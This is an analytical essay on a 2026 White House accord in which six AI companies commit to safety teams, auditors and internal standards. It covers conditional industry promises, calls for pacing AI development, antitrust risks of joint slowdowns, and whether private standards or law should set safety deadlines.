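On 29 September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, represents it in later meetings. The accord provides for voluntary internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

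The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. The table follows Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Date | Commitment | Notice from 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 28 days |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | 28 days |
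| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | 28 days |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 59 days |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members check whether the company is keeping its promises | 59 days |

Four weeks is a very short lead time, but some of the steps are small. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have people who monitor the safety of their models. The step is larger for xAI, because the Future of Life Institute's panel found no evidence in June that it had a meaningful safety team. But the published commitment does not specify the team's required size or whether it can stop a release, so a company could meet the date by giving a few existing employees a new title.

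Auditors are hard to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no standardised external audits of how well companies follow their safety frameworks. When *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) appeared, only two companies, Anthropic and G42, had made notable commitments to commission such reviews. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that developers had paid some of the outsiders who tested their models.

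Six AI companies need at most six auditors, whereas the European assessors whose shortage delayed the medical device rules had more than 20,000 certificates to replace. The shortage in AI is of people who are both expert and independent. An accountancy firm could check that a control exists and that staff use it, as it does with financial controls. It would struggle to judge whether the control would hold against a very capable model, and many of the people who could judge that work for the companies or are paid by them.

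The order of the steps is also odd, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they have standards to audit against. The advantage is that an auditor can point out that a proposed control is impossible to check while the company can still change it. But an auditor who helps write a standard will later be judging its own work. The companies could avoid this by having one firm advise on the standards and another do the audits.

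A greater weakness is that the minimum standards are "internal", which seems to mean that each company writes its own. The six companies could meet the January date with six different sets of standards, as the Seoul signers did with their frameworks. Agreeing on a common set would take much longer. The American securities industry needed more than three years to prepare for next-day settlement.

According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". No known method can guarantee that, so a minimum standard that a company could meet by January would have to require precautions, such as recording everything a model does during a test and cutting off its internet access.

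There is no stated penalty for missing either date. In October, the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The White House was also considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That prospect is the nearest thing to a penalty, but it is a weak one, because regulation prompted by one company's failure would also burden its rivals.

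The accord has an advantage over Seoul because it has only six signers, and on 1 January journalists can ask each of them to name its auditor. The auditors' instructions will matter more than their names. The published dates include no deadline for an auditor to finish its work, so a company could employ one for years without receiving an opinion. The six signers do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which both signed at Seoul, or any Chinese company.

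### Promises that depend on other companies

A company can also promise to act only if enough others do, so that it doesn't risk bearing the cost alone. Consider six companies and a safety measure that costs each adopter 4. Every adoption preserves public trust worth 1 to each company, including those that don't adopt. If all six adopt, each gets 6 − 4 = 2. But any one could drop out, saving 4 and losing only 1. With ordinary promises, therefore, none adopts and each gets 0.

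Now suppose the promise takes effect only when all six companies have signed it. A company that refuses gets 0, because its refusal releases the others too. A company that signs gets 2 if the rest sign and loses nothing if they don't, so each has a reason to sign, and none is bound before the others.

If five signatures are enough, the five adopters get 5 − 4 = 1 each, while the sixth company gets 5 without adopting. Each company may therefore hold back in the hope that the others will sign. Requiring all six signatures removes that temptation but allows a single company to block the agreement. If the measure costs one company 7 instead of 4, joining would leave it with 6 − 7 = −1, so it will refuse.

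Governments have combined such a condition with a date. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was to enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 parties accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it by then. Enough parties ratified it in time. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that had not joined, which made staying out less attractive.

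In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute observes that each offer depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopping at once on identical terms that outsiders can verify. None of the offers specifies what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A company can hold such a position for years without having to act. An offer would be a real commitment if it named the companies that had to join, the deadline for joining and the person who would declare the condition met.

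Even after every company has signed, each could gain by cheating. In the example, a company that secretly skips the measure while the other five adopt it gets 5 a year instead of 2. Suppose the others discover this after one year and stop adopting it too, so that everyone gets 0 from then on. Over three years the cheating company gets 5, less than the 6 it would get if all six kept to the agreement. If discovery takes two years, it gets 10. Checks therefore have to be quick, especially if companies believe that the next few years will decide who leads the industry.

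Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but checking whether the company follows it requires reading internal test results and records of decisions. A pause in training would be harder still to verify, because companies train models inside data centres, often on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers. Inspectors would need an agreed definition of the training that had to stop, records of computing use, and access in every participating country.

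Companies' behaviour under earlier voluntary commitments is consistent with this. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies had done most to keep their promises on marking AI-made content and least on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Outsiders can detect a mark in an image, but they can't tell whether a company has neglected its security or improved it without telling anyone.

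### Asking governments to set the pace

Many people in the industry now want governments to provide what joint promises lack. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call.

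*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law for the leading developers that would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the law would also make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

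The wait is an unusual deadline because it starts with an event at each company rather than on a set date. It would give evaluators time to examine a model before it had influenced its successor, and unlike a fixed date, it could not become outdated. But outsiders cannot see when a company starts to use a model internally, so the rule would depend on the evaluators Amodei wants to place inside the companies. It would also need a shared definition of "much stronger".

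David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the firms it regulates, for example through rules that only large firms can afford. The charge is plausible for some of Amodei's proposals. If assessments and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. Mistral made a related complaint about safety rankings, telling Axios in July that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is also a risk.

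Regulatory capture is a less convincing explanation for the wait. The wait would most hurt the company with the strongest model, which stands to lose part of its lead, while a small company that builds on other firms' models would hardly notice it. Legislators could answer much of the charge of capture by applying the law only above a high level of spending on training. They could also look at which companies support which clauses. A large company's support for a rule it already follows is weak evidence of the rule's value, but support for a rule that would delay its own next model is better evidence of sincerity.

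### Competition law

American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about agreements to fix prices or limit output. Courts give little weight to good intentions. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that firms cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

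On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers will have to show that an agreement existed, and several executives expressing the same opinion in public does not prove one. Competitors may also lobby together for a law without breaching competition rules. But the case shows the risk companies would run by signing a private agreement to delay their models.

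Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver of competition law for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about some of that work. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum reported in February 2026 that its members had shared such information, but gave no details. Courts also tend to be more lenient towards common technical standards, weighing their benefits against any harm to competition.

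Companies therefore have the most legal freedom to agree on a common date where one is most useful, on matters such as report formats. They have the least freedom to agree to hold back a profitable product, so companies that want to delay models together need a government to order the delay, or at least authorise it.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The history of car emissions supports their caution, because an exemption for "safety cooperation" might also have protected the carmakers accused of conspiring to delay pollution controls. But the settlement in that case banned the carmakers from sharing research, which shows that restrictions can also block useful cooperation. Guidance that listed permitted subjects, such as test methods and incident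 reports, would remove much of the uncertainty without allowing companies to agree on release dates. Congress gave companies similarly limited protection in 1998 so that they could share information about year 2000 faults.

### Private standards or law

Companies can produce standards much faster than legislatures can. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, before any law required one. The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 now require such frameworks, and legislators had working examples to draw on. Companies can also revise their own rules as the technology changes. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy since February 2026, while the EU spent that period mostly debating when its existing rules should start. Private promises can also cross borders. The Seoul signers came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia,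 and no single law covers all of them.

Private standards could also improve a great deal without new inventions. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company which copied the best existing practice on each of their 65 criteria would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Published comparisons encourage this, because companies care about their reputation with recruits and customers. So far, however, the clearest example of companies moving in the same direction is that they have weakened their pause commitments.

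The Seoul record is the best argument for a law. Most signers published a document as promised, but few did the harder part. A law can also bind companies that never signed, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, at least where they sell, and a law removes the problem with competition law. At the time of the Seoul summit, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, said that regulation would have to accompany the voluntary promise, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Legal deadlines seem to have had some effect already. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. Mistral, which ignored the Seoul date, has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

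A law that relies on companies' own standards can weaken those standards. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a company can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. Legislators can prevent this by setting minimum content for the frameworks. They could then leave the technical detail to the industry and set the date themselves, as the securities regulator did for next-day settlement.

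The size of the penalty matters as much as the date. If a model earns $10 million a day, a safety rule that requires a 60-day wait costs the company $600 million in sales. A $1 million fine equals less than two and a half hours of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company that earns $20 billion a year. That would only match the gain from ignoring the rule, even if the regulator were certain to notice. If the regulator caught half of such breaches, the fine would have to exceed $1.2 billion, or 6 per cent of turnover, to outweigh the gain. The EU's power to take a model off the market could cost a company far more than the fine.
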